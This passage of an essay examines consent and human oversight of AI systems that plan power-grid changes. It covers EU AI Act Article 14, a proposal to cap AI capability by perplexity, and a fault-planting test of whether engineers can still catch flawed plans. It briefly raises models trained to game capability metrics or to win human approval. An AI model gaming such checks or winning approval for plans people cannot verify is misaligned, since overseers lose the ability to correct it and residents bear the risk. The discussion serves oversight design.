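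Green reaches a similar position, which he calls societal informed consent. Since nobody could send a consent form to everyone in the United States, he wants elected officials to take part in a public conversation about which uses of AI people accept. Otherwise, he expects the producers' lawyers to decide. He is right about who decides by default, but "consent" is a misleading word for the remedy, because a vote binds the people who lost it, and the residents of two small towns could lose every vote on who goes without power. A legislature gives collective authorization, which can make the plan permissible only if the minority keeps rights that the majority can't vote away and has someone to argue its case.

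Individual rights can do more where a service reaches people one at a time. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) discusses AI agents that diagnose patients in sub-Saharan Africa, sometimes through a phone interface that never discloses that an AI is involved. It argues that patients have a right to know that an agent is analysing their data, to refuse it and to ask for a human review. Patients can exercise these rights without understanding how the agent works, but they need a clinician they can reach. Where clinicians are scarce, a patient who refuses the agent may get no diagnosis.

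### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act protects affected people partly through the people who oversee AI systems. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include safety components in the supply of electricity, so the article would probably cover a system that controls a grid's overload protection.

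Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system in a safe state. The overseer must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

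The article doesn't require anyone to follow the system's reasoning. That is sensible, because an overseer who knows that the system does badly in ice storms can reject its plan for an ice storm without following it. But the article assumes that somebody can find out the system's limitations, which is hard when its plans go beyond what engineers can test. The safe-state requirement is more demanding than it looks, because a stop button would meet it only if the developer had built the plan in safe stages from the start.

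The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The Digital Omnibus amendments move it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. Until then, European operators have to rely on other law and on whatever their employers provide. Even afterwards, Article 14 will not give the residents a say, because the overseer answers to the utility, not to them.

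### Keeping the gap small

All these substitutes work better when the approver's understanding is not too far behind the AI system's. An engineer can check a theorem's statement, settle the last point in a debate or write a useful prohibition only if they still partly understand the plan. Developers could therefore limit how far AI systems get ahead of the people who must approve their actions. In Levinson and Pozen's terms, that would change the background conditions of consent instead of adjusting its rules.

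On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

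Such an agreement needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. It takes little computation to measure and gives a single number. Perplexity has fallen steadily as developers have trained larger models on more text.

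Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at planning changes to a grid without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models this way and still comply. If the training rewarded people's approval, people could then face systems that are no better at predicting text but more practised at winning approval.

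Perplexity is also a poor measure of the distance between people and machines. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people did worse at this task than even small models of the time, which were too unreliable to be trusted with critical infrastructure. So there is no natural way to base the limit on human ability, and companies would have to set it by comparing models with one another.

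Approval depends on whether people can still tell a good plan from a bad one. A utility could measure this by planting known faults in realistic plans and counting how many its engineers find with the best tools, including proof checkers and AI critics. The result would depend on the people and tools as well as the model, so training the engineers would improve it. The test would be imperfect, because the faults that people know how to plant are probably easier to find than those a more capable system might introduce. But if the engineers began to miss most of the planted faults, the utility would know that its approvals had stopped working. It should then go back to plans its engineers can check, even if that means accepting a 2% yearly chance of a regional blackout instead of the 1% predicted by the system.
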